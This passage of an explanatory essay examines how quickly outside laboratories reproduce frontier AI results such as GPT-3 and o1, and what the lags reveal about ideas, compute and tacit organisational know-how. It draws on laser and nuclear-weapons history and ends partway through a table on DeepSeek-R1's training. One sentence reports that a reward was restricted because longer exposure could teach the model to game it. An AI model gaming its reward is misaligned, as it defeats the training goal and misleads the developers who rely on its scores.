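# How long outside laboratories take to reproduce frontier AI results, and what that shows about where the know-how sits

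## Replication lag and the three places where know-how can sit

Other laboratories usually match a new result in artificial intelligence, but the time they take, called the replication lag, varies widely. In May 2020 the American company OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). A team at Meta was the first outside group to openly set out to rebuild GPT-3 and finish, 23 months later. In September 2024 OpenAI showed o1, a reasoning model (a language model that works through a long chain of steps before it answers). The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that matched o1, about four months later.

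Both followers needed ideas, computer chips and people who could run a large training project. Two dates are not enough to tell which of these held them back. Know-how here means whatever a group needs to reproduce a result, beyond money and goodwill.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Building one from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts. Staff first gather text from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a form that a model can learn from.

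In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in this text, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers measure the amount of computation, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common approximation for the total is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

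Pretraining yields a base model, which has broad knowledge but little training in how to use it. Developers then refine it in post-training, by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives an unusually full account of this stage. The company's researchers gave a base model problems in mathematics, coding and logic. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and simple rules checked whether the final answers were right. Over 10,400 steps its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This first version wrote poorly and mixed languages within one answer, so for the released model the researchers alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on example answers.

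Before the final training run, developers try out settings on smaller models, and some large runs fail. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from late 2022 by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates that compute cost $12 million for GPT-3's final run and $49 million for the whole project, including trial and error. By those estimates, about three quarters of the spending on compute went on work other than the final run. The figures are an outsider's best guesses with wide margins (the second ranges from $15 million to $130 million), but a follower that knows only the size of the final run will underestimate the cost of the project.

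### What a laboratory lets others see

For a given result, the leader is the laboratory that shows it first, and a follower is any outside group that tries to match it. A company can lead on one result while following on another. Google and its sister laboratory DeepMind, for example, were followers on GPT-3. In recent years OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have done most of the leading, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Many of the closest followers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish open-weight models, whose parameters ("weights") anyone can download. How much a follower has to find out alone depends on what the leader releases.

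| The leader releases | Outsiders gain | Outsiders still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Only a demonstration | Knowledge that the result is possible | The method, and any means of testing the model |
| Outputs, through a service | Answers to questions of their choice, which can double as training examples | The weights and the method |
| Weights | A working model to run, examine and train further | The data and the recipe behind it |
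| A paper | The method, as far as the developer chose to describe it | Working code, data, and whatever the paper omits |
| Code | The procedure in a form that runs | Data, compute and often the best settings |
| Training data | The raw material | Compute, and practice in using the data |

These releases do not fall into a single order of openness, because the labs disclosed different parts of their work. OpenAI described GPT-3 at length in a paper but kept the weights, while DeepSeek published R1's weights and a detailed paper without the training data. OpenAI did not release the experimental model that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025.

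*What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, gives some idea of the middle of the range. Of its 41 model entries, 27 offer open weights, and only 14 also give the wider access to development resources that a rebuild would require. These counts overstate the field's openness, because the audit normally admitted a model only if its developer had written an official technical report, and none of the 41 is closed. The auditors also left out reinforcement learning, although the international report attributes much of the recent gain in capability to post-training.

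### Replication, emulation and the clock

Replication here means that an outside group builds a system meant to reproduce a particular result by the same or an equivalent method. Emulation means reaching similar performance without trying to copy the method. Replication lag is the time from a result's first public showing until an outside group publicly matches it.

Suppose a follower takes an open-weight base model, fine-tunes it on 1,000 worked answers from a rival's reasoning model, and then equals the rival on a mathematics test. This is close to a real case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that researchers have tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. The follower has emulated the rival's score but has not replicated the result, because it never ran the reinforcement learning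 that taught the rival to reason, and without the rival's model it would have had nothing to learn from. Its lag measures how quickly it could get the rival's outputs. A second follower might work out the training method for itself and reach the same score on the same day, and its lag would be identical.

Emulation can also be entirely independent. DeepMind trained Gopher, a larger and better model than GPT-3, without setting out to copy GPT-3. According to Rethink Priorities, Gopher existed seven months after GPT-3's publication, but DeepMind did not publish it until December 2021, about 19 months after GPT-3. OpenAI had also held back the GPT-3 paper for an estimated four months. The lag between two publications can therefore be longer or shorter than the lag between the two pieces of work.

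Rethink Priorities counted a model as a replication only if it was trained from scratch with the same architecture and scored within 2% of the original on the same tests. Meta's OPT-175B met this standard, but after readers objected that it was much worse than GPT-3 in actual use, Ben Cottier, who wrote the study, replied that he would probably no longer class it as a successful replication. If he is right, GPT-3 took at least 23 months to replicate. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that DeepSeek trained R1 with a method equivalent to o1's, because OpenAI has never published that method in full.

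### Three places for know-how

**Published ideas.** DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which a team including its own researchers had published in 2024 as a simpler form of a method that OpenAI published in 2017. For each question, the program gives every one of the model's answers an "advantage":

advantage = (answer's reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

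If 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1 and the other 12 earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program then adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely, while limiting how far any one update can go. Anyone can read this and write the code, but a group that has done reinforcement learning before will get more out of it than one that hasn't. Economists call this readiness to use outside knowledge absorptive capacity.

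Publishing a result also shows other laboratories that it can be achieved. Cottier's best guess is that knowing GPT-3 existed sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. He could not separate the effect of the paper from the effects of publicity or inside knowledge.

**Compute.** A laboratory learns much of what it knows from trial runs, which consume compute. Compute and know-how can also substitute for each other. Rethink Priorities estimated what rebuilding GPT-3 would have taken at 2022 prices. With a total compute budget of about $2 million, a group would have needed staff and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had, because there was almost no room for error. With about $10 million, it could have afforded failed runs and rented machines, and four people with two years' combined experience of training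 billion-parameter models would have been enough. The estimate comes from a simple model, so I would not rely on the exact figures, but the trade-off is plausible.

**Institutional engineering** is the code, data pipelines, test routines, division of labour and habits by which an organisation trains models reliably. One sign of it is hardware utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that a training run achieves. OpenAI reported 21% for GPT-3 and Meta 47% for OPT-175B, which would more than double the work done per hour on identical chips. Cottier cautions that teams may measure utilisation differently, and newer chips account for more of the fall in cost between the two models than higher utilisation does. Meta's engineers also relied on training software that Nvidia and Microsoft had made public, so some of this know-how had spread beyond the companies that developed it.

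Some know-how consists of small details that are easily lost. *DeepSeek-R1* reports lowering a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words, because higher values produced incoherent text. DeepSeek also used one kind of reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, after finding that longer exposure could teach the model to game it. DeepSeek published both lessons, and each fits in a sentence, but a group that didn't know them might need weeks and a good deal of compute to discover them.

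*AlphaLab* (2026) reproduces that situation on a small scale, with AI agents (models that plan and act through software tools) in place of engineers. The agents had 50 experiments in which to improve the training of a small language model, and they recorded lessons in a "playbook" as they worked. When the researchers took the playbook away, the agents had to relearn lessons from earlier experiments, such as which software option to switch off, and used some of their experiments on settings already known to be bad. This is only one task at toy scale, but it shows that know-how can be written down in full and still help only those who have access to it.

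In practice the three places overlap. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute the differences in performance among 809 language models to training compute, progress shared by all developers, the steady advantage of particular developers, and a remainder specific to each model. The first two correspond fairly well to compute and published ideas. The third mixes engineering skill with private datasets and stronger in-house models to distil from. Their compute formula, 6 × N × D, also leaves out experiments, so a laboratory that became efficient by running a great many trials would appear in their data to have a better recipe.

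### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Some know-how stays in an organisation because its holders keep it secret, and some because they have never put it into words or cannot. The second sort is tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi (1962) gave the classic statement in *Tacit Knowing*: "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may hold a mistaken theory of it. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but Polanyi held that the lists are useless until the students have practised at the bedside. He answered the objection that people do teach skills by saying that every instruction leaves a gap, which the pupil has to bridge by his own effort, and that in doing so the pupil discovers something the teacher was unable to tell him.

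Polanyi allowed that study can make some of this knowledge explicit, and language models may now speed that up. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), models that saw examples of experts' behaviour wrote out the unstated knowledge behind it. Responses improved when a model was given these notes, though not with Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model from March 2024. The finding is stronger evidence about knowledge that experts have merely left unsaid than about skills that show only in practice, such as sensing early that a training run is going wrong.

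Polanyi's examples are individuals. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied the team that navigates a US Navy ship, treating the group, its charts and its instruments as one unit. Crew members take sightings, pass them on and plot them, and together they work out the ship's position. Hutchins argued that a group can have abilities nobody could predict from knowing its members, and that a person with a tool has very different abilities from the same person without it. In computer simulations of communicating groups, he also found that more communication among members does not always help.

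If a follower laboratory lacks the tacit knowledge Polanyi described, hiring one experienced person should bring in much of it. If Hutchins's view fits better, that person arrives without the code, test routines and colleagues they worked with, and the follower has to rebuild these around them. Neither man was writing about software, where copying a file can transfer a good part of what Hutchins described, so choosing between their views requires evidence from AI projects.

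Where the know-how sits matters for forecasts of AI systems that automate AI research. Laboratories already use agents to write code and run experiments, and *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes much of the work passing from researchers to machines. If published ideas are most of what a frontier result requires, agents that can rebuild results from papers would bring a follower close to reproducing it. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), a system called Faraday learned to reproduce single figures from papers at reduced scale. Its developers report that the skill carried over to full-scale versions that needed up to eight hours and eight chips, but they tried only eight tasks, once each, and reproducing a figure is much easier than reproducing a frontier model. If compute is the constraint, agents will have to wait for chips, as people do. If the know-how sits in institutional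 engineering, a leading laboratory can give its own agents the code and the records of past failures, which an outsider's agents would lack.

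## What a lag can and cannot show

To match a rival's result, a laboratory has to notice it, decide that it is worth the money, find a method, obtain chips and data, write and debug the training code, run it, and prepare the model for release. The replication lag covers all of this. These jobs overlap, because laboratories order chips while their researchers are still testing methods. The lag is therefore not the sum of the time each job takes, and even someone with the project's diary may not be able to work out how much of the delay came from missing ideas and how much from missing chips.

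### Overlapping stages

Take an invented follower that spends one month noticing a result and deciding to match it. Its researchers then need three months to find the method and two more to engineer it, while other staff spend four months obtaining chips and two gathering data. The run takes three months and cannot begin until everything else is ready. Preparing the release takes one more. The stages add up to 16 months, but the follower releases after 10:

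lag = 1 + max(3 + 2, 4, 2) + 3 + 1 = 10 months

Here "max" picks the largest of the three figures in brackets, because the longest path through the project sets the finishing date. If the chips had arrived in one month instead of four, the follower would still have needed 10 months, because the method and the engineering took five months. If the leader had published its method, so that the search took no time, the lag would have fallen only to nine months, because the follower would still have waited four months for chips. With both changes, the lag would have fallen to seven months. Changing chips and ideas separately therefore makes them seem to explain a total of one month of delay, although together they explain three.

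A lab that needs a new training run to reproduce a result will lag by at least the length of that run. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI, describes a hypothetical follower that learns a closed model's innovations on the day of release but still needs a run of, say, three months, during which the leader pulls further ahead. If a lag is shorter than a training run, the follower probably started before the announcement or only had to refine a base model it already had. In either case, the lag is weak evidence of how hard the result was to reproduce from scratch.

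At the noticing stage, a rival's breakthrough can convince a follower that a similar project would succeed. The follower may have had the method, the chips and the engineers for a year and lacked only that conviction. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect.

### Time that outsiders do not see

Public dates also hide work at both ends. Suppose the leader completes a result at month 0 and holds it for some time before showing it. The follower's release comes one observed lag after that showing, but the follower had finished earlier and spent the last part of the lag preparing its release. Counting from month 0, this gives:

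gap between internal completions = observed lag + leader's holding time − follower's release preparation

If the observed lag is four months, the leader held its result for six, and the follower spent one month on its release, then the follower finished its work 4 + 6 − 1 = 9 months after the leader did. That gap, more than twice the observed lag, measures how far ahead the leader is. The follower needed at most three months after the leader's announcement to finish its own version. This is the better figure for how quickly an outsider can respond to a public result, though it understates the time needed if the follower had begun before the announcement.

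The correction can also shrink the gap. DeepMind held Gopher for about 12 months before publishing it, so the corrected gap between GPT-3 and Gopher is 19 + 4 − 12 = 11 months, rather than the 19 months between their publications.

Outsiders usually have to guess the holding time, and each month added to the guess adds a month to the estimated gap. In the first example, a holding time of two months would make the gap five months, and one of 10 months would make it 13. The formula also assumes that the leader shows the same thing that it completed, but a laboratory may keep improving a model while it waits. In a few cases outside AI, the dates are known. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a sociologist's study of physicists learning to build a new laser, records that the inventors first operated it early in 1968 but announced it only in 1970, because it was classified. Anyone who copied it within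 three months of the announcement would still have been more than two years behind them.

### Why know-how has no fixed share

Even if the gap between completions were known exactly, there would be no single way to divide it into a percentage from compute and a percentage from know-how when these inputs multiply each other.

Suppose a model's capability equals the quality of its training recipe times the amount of compute. A follower with recipe quality 1 and compute 1 has a capability of 1. A leader with recipe quality 2 and compute 5 has a capability of 10, so the gap is 9. The recipe's share of that gap depends on which input the follower improves first.

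| Order of improvement | Gain from the recipe | Gain from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe first (1 → 2 → 10) | 1, or 11% | 8, or 89% |
| Compute first (1 → 5 → 10) | 5, or 56% | 4, or 44% |

Both rows are arithmetically correct. Analysts often avoid this problem by using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. On that scale the recipe accounts for 30% of the gap and compute for 70%, whatever the order. This convention is reasonable, but it works only if a given recipe multiplies capability by the same factor at every scale. Epoch AI points out that some innovations, including the Transformer (the network design behind almost all current language models), save a larger proportion of compute as training compute grows. The value of such a recipe therefore depends on how much compute its owner has.

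A better recipe can make up for having less compute. Suppose capability is recipe quality multiplied by compute, and the leader's capability is 10. One laboratory can match it with a recipe of 5 and compute of 2, less than half of what the leader used, and another with a recipe of 1 and compute of 10. If both take four months, their lags are identical. An observer who saw only one of them would conclude that catching up depends on ideas in the first case, or on chips in the second.

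We can say how the lag would change if only one input changed. The prediction depends on which of the three places the know-how sits in. The table gives the predictions for a follower that is well supplied with everything except the input named at the head of each column.

| What happens | Ideas are scarce | Compute is scarce | Institutional engineering is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader publishes its method | The lag shrinks to little more than a training run, even for newcomers | Little changes for groups without enough chips | Experienced laboratories follow quickly, and newcomers fail with the paper in hand |
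| Compute becomes plentiful | Rich groups stay behind until they find the method | The lag shrinks to little more than a run | Rich newcomers spend their chips on failed runs and improve with practice |
| Staff move from leader to follower | One well-informed person closes most of the gap | Little changes | One person helps somewhat, and a group that has worked together helps much more |
| Outsiders see only the leader's outputs | Lags are long and depend on who has the right idea | The groups with the most chips find a method first, because they can try more | The groups that have done similar work find a method first |

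The first two rows separate the explanations best. If a newcomer with money, chips and a full published method still fails, that is strong evidence for institutional engineering, while immediate success is strong evidence against it. Staff moves are harder to interpret, because a researcher who moves brings secret ideas as well as practical skill, and an outsider cannot tell which one helped. Epoch AI also notes that people move in both directions between laboratories with little compute and richer ones. The last row is the weakest test, because the laboratories with the most chips are often the most experienced too, and because a follower can train directly on the outputs it sees.

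### Copies that failed

Collins studied a case similar to the one in the top row of the table. The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser was a gas laser that ran at a higher pressure than anyone else had managed. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, most of it for parts that any laser laboratory would have, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Money and materials were therefore not the main obstacle.

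In the summer of 1971, eighteen months after the first news of the laser, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later staff at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from people who already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Four of the 12 transfers he mapped involved someone moving for a longer period. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built the laser failed.

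Physics Today's *Q&A* with Collins explains why the laser failed for those who built it from a circuit diagram. They put the heavy capacitor on the bench, the natural place for it, which made the wire to the top electrode too long. The diagram was accurate but did not show distances. Visitors to a working laboratory saw that its staff had built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

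Often the builders did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very exact machining. One group that received the equations could not machine electrodes that exactly. Another group shaped its electrodes roughly with templates and a file, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of these groups' lasers worked.

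Collins's evidence has weaknesses as a measure of tacit knowledge. Some of the physicists were competitors who answered visitors' questions truthfully and volunteered nothing, so part of the trouble was ordinary secrecy. He also admitted that a new, experimental field was unusually suitable for illustrating his thesis. Pinch (2013) questions some of the examples in Collins's later writing on tacit knowledge and the conclusions he draws from them. In a later case, of physicists who were slow to repeat a measurement, Collins (2001) attributed "at least some" of the delay to tacit knowledge, and evidence of this kind cannot support a much stronger claim.

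Written instructions can also improve. Collins mentions one unusually full article that included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. A university group trying to follow it first telephoned the writers, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

### Copying the bomb

Nuclear weapons programmes have been among the best-funded copying projects. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on interviews with American weapons designers and the history of several countries' programmes to argue that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned it from the old, reviving it later would partly mean reinventing it.

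MacKenzie and Spinardi's record, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), starts with the wartime American laboratory at Los Alamos. Its first plans were for about 40 people, but less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physicist Eugene Wigner had told a colleague that the design would be easy once the nuclear material was available. The project produced its first explosion in 1945, three years after it began. The Soviet team then received a detailed description and diagram of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and decided to copy it, which took four years. Britain took five years, although more than 20 British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and some of them had written a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating its work. By 1952, more than 1,000 British staff were working on the weapon itself.

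Those durations are hard to interpret because every country in the comparison had to produce its own uranium or plutonium as well as design the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. Countries also differed in urgency, money and skills. For these reasons, the two researchers ruled out any conclusion of the form "it takes x months or years". Replication times in AI have much the same problem, since a laboratory that takes a year to replicate a result may have spent most of it waiting for chips.

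Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, did not have this problem, because it could draw on the national stock of material. Its staff also had access to Los Alamos's documents, yet their first two tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in the CIA's journal, treats Livermore as an excellent example of how hard tacit knowledge is to transfer. The case is weaker evidence than it appears, because Livermore had deliberately chosen designs unlike those of Los Alamos. Its staff had little practice, and a group that copied existing designs might have done better.

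Two other facts count against the strongest claims for tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that the first tests of the overseas programmes all seem to have succeeded. Three of the four other countries that went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb also did so faster than the United States. The researchers inferred that tacit knowledge may matter less for developing a hydrogen bomb than for developing a first atomic bomb.

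A Livermore exercise supports the same conclusion for design on paper. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory gave three young physicists, chosen for their ignorance of weapons, only unclassified sources and asked for a credible design. They submitted proposed tests to anonymous weapons designers, who worked out the results. The laboratory did not ask them to build the bomb, the work that had occupied most of the staff at Los Alamos.

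Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. He adds that such knowledge can be built into equipment. An early version of PCR, a method of copying DNA, needed a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories now buy a machine. Public training software plays a similar role in AI, so a given result should become quicker to reproduce as tools take over its difficult parts.

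### Learning by doing research

*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) gives the standard explanation in economics for why some followers need less help than others. A firm's research creates new knowledge and also builds its absorptive capacity, which includes the ability to recognise which outside discoveries matter. The paper draws on the finding in psychology that people learn most easily what connects with something they already know. In one experiment, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did.

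Moving from individuals to firms, they argued that a firm's absorptive capacity depends on links among its members, including knowledge of who knows what. New recruits cannot supply all of this, because much of the detailed knowledge of how a firm works is tacit and comes only with experience inside it. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may face what they called "lockout", in which it no longer recognizes the signs that it should return, and returning costs more each year.

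Cohen and Levinthal modeled how much firms spend on research and tested the model's predictions against company data. Those tests concern what firms spend in order to learn, so they bear only indirectly on how fast firms copy. The work implies that a follower's lag depends on years of preparation before the lag began. If a laboratory matches a result in four months after five years of similar research, that does not show that a new laboratory could match it as quickly.

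### What this implies for automated researchers

These studies support an argument for doubting that AI systems able to do the work of individual researchers would quickly take over frontier research. It has four premises:

1. Building a frontier system takes know-how that publications and chips do not supply.
2. Organisations hold much of this know-how, spread across people, code, records and routines, so that no single member has all of it.
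3. An AI system that does one researcher's work supplies individual skill, and running many copies supplies more of the same.
4. Outsiders acquire an organisation's know-how slowly, through contact with it or through trials of their own.

If all four hold, automated researchers working outside the leading organisations would be limited by something their individual ability does not provide. The laser and weapons cases support the first premise for those technologies. The laser case is less helpful on the second, because a visit or a student placement could be enough to transfer the skill of building a laser. Dennis similarly describes how the physicist Merle Tuve secured his cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, by hiring a graduate of the Berkeley laboratory that had invented it. This suggests that one person can carry the know-how. The large staffs of the weapons programmes fit the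 second premise better.

Lags, whether long or short, are a limited test of the second and fourth premises because followers are organisations too. When DeepSeek matched o1, a company with its own code, chips and experienced staff caught up with another such company. A short lag is evidence that know-how passed between organisations quickly, or that the follower had already built its own. It does not show whether an individual, human or artificial, could have done the same without an organisation, so someone who expects rapid automation cannot cite it as proof that individual skill is enough. Short lags do weaken the fourth premise, since they show that some outsiders need only months. Newly founded laboratories and very small teams would make a better test, since they have little organisation to draw on.

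The other objection is to the third premise. If a leading laboratory gives its agents its code and records, each copy starts with much of what the organisation knows. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as whatever can be stored and copied "by impersonal means", with computer files among the examples. By that definition, much of institutional engineering in AI is explicit. A laser's circuit diagram left out the length of a wire because nobody thought it worth recording, whereas a training program contains every setting it uses, including those whose importance nobody has understood. The analogy with lasers therefore fails on this point, in a way that favours automation.

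Files are not enough, though. In the interviews, weapons designers described using judgement to decide which parts of a computer simulation to trust, and said that newcomers needed about five years to become useful. One had tried to write a classified textbook of the craft and given up because the subject was "too dynamic". Some designers had a motive to stress this because they were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, but the researchers noted that colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The counterpart in AI would be a sense of which small-scale results will hold up in a large run. Agents might acquire it by running experiments, as people do, but they would need compute.

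The inheritance objection also favours leaders over followers, because an outsider's agents would have only public knowledge to inherit. Epoch AI expects something similar among companies, because those at the frontier can run more of the best AI systems on their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same. The argument about organisations is therefore a weak reason to think that automation will stall inside a leading laboratory, but a stronger reason to doubt that an outsider with capable agents would soon catch up.

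### Reproducing and originating

A replication lag measures how long a follower takes to reach a result it already knows is possible. The follower also knows roughly what the result looks like and can skip some of the dead ends. The Soviet bomb team still repeated much of the American work, but the information it had made it confident enough to pursue fewer approaches in parallel.

The TEA laser shows how different the first step can be from later ones. Its inventors persisted with trial and error despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not work, and a journal rejected their article as not particularly interesting. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind them in building the more complicated second version. Judged by that lag, both were close rivals, yet the idea behind the simpler first version, which started the field, seems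 not to have occurred to either.

Cohen and Levinthal argued that the ability to absorb existing knowledge and the ability to create new knowledge develop in such similar ways that there is little reason to separate them. If they are right, a laboratory that reproduces frontier results quickly is also acquiring much of what it needs to produce its own, and so are agents that learn by replication. The laser case suggests that it is still possible to have one ability without the other, at least for a single idea. An AI system that rebuilt every frontier result within a month of its announcement would show a great deal of engineering skill, but this would not test whether it could have chosen the right direction before anyone else had shown that it would produce results.

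## From o1 to open reasoning models

Other laboratories matched OpenAI's o1 within months, and the case is unusually well documented. While OpenAI kept its method secret, several outside groups published their guesses about how o1 worked. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a working method of its own. Comparing the guesses with that method helps show what outsiders could infer from OpenAI's announcement and what they could learn only by experiment.

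OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024 and the full model on 5 December. By then the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had shown their own reasoning models, R1-Lite and QwQ. Google followed with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, and the Beijing company Moonshot AI published a report on its model Kimi k1.5.

| Date | Release | Days after o1-preview |
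|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite, a preview in DeepSeek's chat service | 69 |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba's QwQ, a preview with open weights | 77 |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI's full o1 | 84 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, with open weights and a paper | 130 |
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528, an update of R1 | 258 |

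DeepSeek claimed that R1-Lite matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests. Outsiders could try R1-Lite, but they could not see how DeepSeek had made it because the company did not publish the weights or a paper at the time.

### What OpenAI showed and what it withheld

OpenAI released o1-preview with a blog post, a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) and some worked examples. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling of Search and Learning*, took two main facts from these documents. OpenAI named reinforcement learning as the main technique, and it reported that o1's performance rose steadily with more compute, both during reinforcement learning and when answering. From the examples, which included coding, cipher and chemistry problems, Zeng's group listed six habits of the model, such as splitting a task into parts, proposing alternatives and correcting its own mistakes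 as it went.

OpenAI withheld o1's algorithm, reward, training data and full chains of reasoning. Users saw only a summary of the reasoning, which made it harder for other laboratories to collect the full chains and train on them.

Earlier public clues had pointed towards reasoning. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) mention a paper on process rewards and OpenAI's hiring of the researcher Noam Brown. A process reward scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward scores only the final answer. Brown was known for poker programs that search ahead before they act. By mid-2024, according to the same analysis, every major laboratory was publishing research on test-time compute, which means getting better answers by computing for longer. Together, these clues gave good reason to expect that o1 scored individual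 steps and searched among them.

### What outsiders guessed before R1

A team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University began work on the day OpenAI announced o1. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the team's progress up to 8 October, less than four weeks later. The team wanted to document its attempts, including failures, so that other groups would not have to repeat them. It did not aim to match o1, which it thought unrealistic with the information it had.

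Qin's team made four attempts to produce long chains of reasoning. In the main one, they trained a model to score each step, built a tree of possible solutions to each problem, and wrote out a route through the tree as one long text, including wrong turns and corrections. They fine-tuned a small mathematics model on these texts and called the approach "journey learning". Ordinary fine-tuning, which they called "shortcut learning", shows a model only the direct route to the answer. With 327 examples, journey learning beat shortcut learning by 8.4% and 8.0% in two comparisons on a set of 500 mathematics problems. The team believed journey learning was the most crucial part of o1 that they had decoded. The result shows that a model can learn from recorded mistakes, and from few examples, but it is not evidence that OpenAI trained o1 on such texts.

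Zhang, Wu and colleagues at Beijing Jiaotong University tried to replicate o1 for programming in *O1-CODER* (2024). They planned a cycle built around Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that tries many continuations from a position, follows each to the end, and credits every earlier move with the outcome. In their version, a move was a step in sketching a program, and the outcome depended on whether the finished program compiled and passed its tests. The steps labelled this way would train a process reward model, which would guide reinforcement learning, and the improved model would produce data for the next round.

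Zhang's group reported results only for the early parts of this cycle, and none for reinforcement learning, the step they considered most crucial. Coding datasets often lack enough test cases, so the group trained a model to write them. After training, 89.2% of its tests agreed with known correct programs. Asking models to reason in pseudocode (a rough outline of a program) lowered the share of problems solved by 5 to 10 percentage points for three of the four models the group tried, though all four did better at the final step once they were on a correct reasoning path.

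Zeng and colleagues proposed the most general plan, which had four components: a model that already has some human-like reasoning habits, a reward, search and learning. They gave search a central place and used AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, as their example. AlphaGo Zero used search to find better moves than its network would choose alone, trained the network on those moves, and then searched again with the better network. They expected a model like o1 to use search both in training, to produce good examples, and when answering users. They warned that more search when answering can make results worse, because the model that scores the steps has to score cases unlike those it trained on.

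All three groups treated scoring individual steps as important, because a solution may run to thousands of tokens and a single verdict at the end does not show which steps helped. Zeng and colleagues therefore discussed ways to turn a "sparse" reward for the outcome into a "dense" one spread over the steps.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek's researchers did not use step scores. They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, the company's own pretrained model, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. They also skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples because they hypothesized that human solutions would limit what the model tried. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition, as described in the opening section.

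The researchers prompted R1-Zero to write its reasoning and then its answer, each in its own marked section. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a coding problem, it ran the model's code against tests. R1-Zero also received a reward, with equal weight, for using the marked sections. None of the reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound. The researchers left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because a program cannot easily check them.

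During training the answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. The word "wait" suddenly became much more common in the passages where it did so. After step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

Qin's team had tried to write reflection and backtracking into the training data. R1-Zero showed much the same behaviour without being fine-tuned on examples of it. However, the behaviour may not have come from reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that V3-Base was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and on some web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models.

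R1-Zero's output was hard to read, so DeepSeek built the released model in four further stages. The table gives the model's scores after each stage on AIME, a mathematics competition, and Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness.

| Model | What the researchers did | AIME 2024 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
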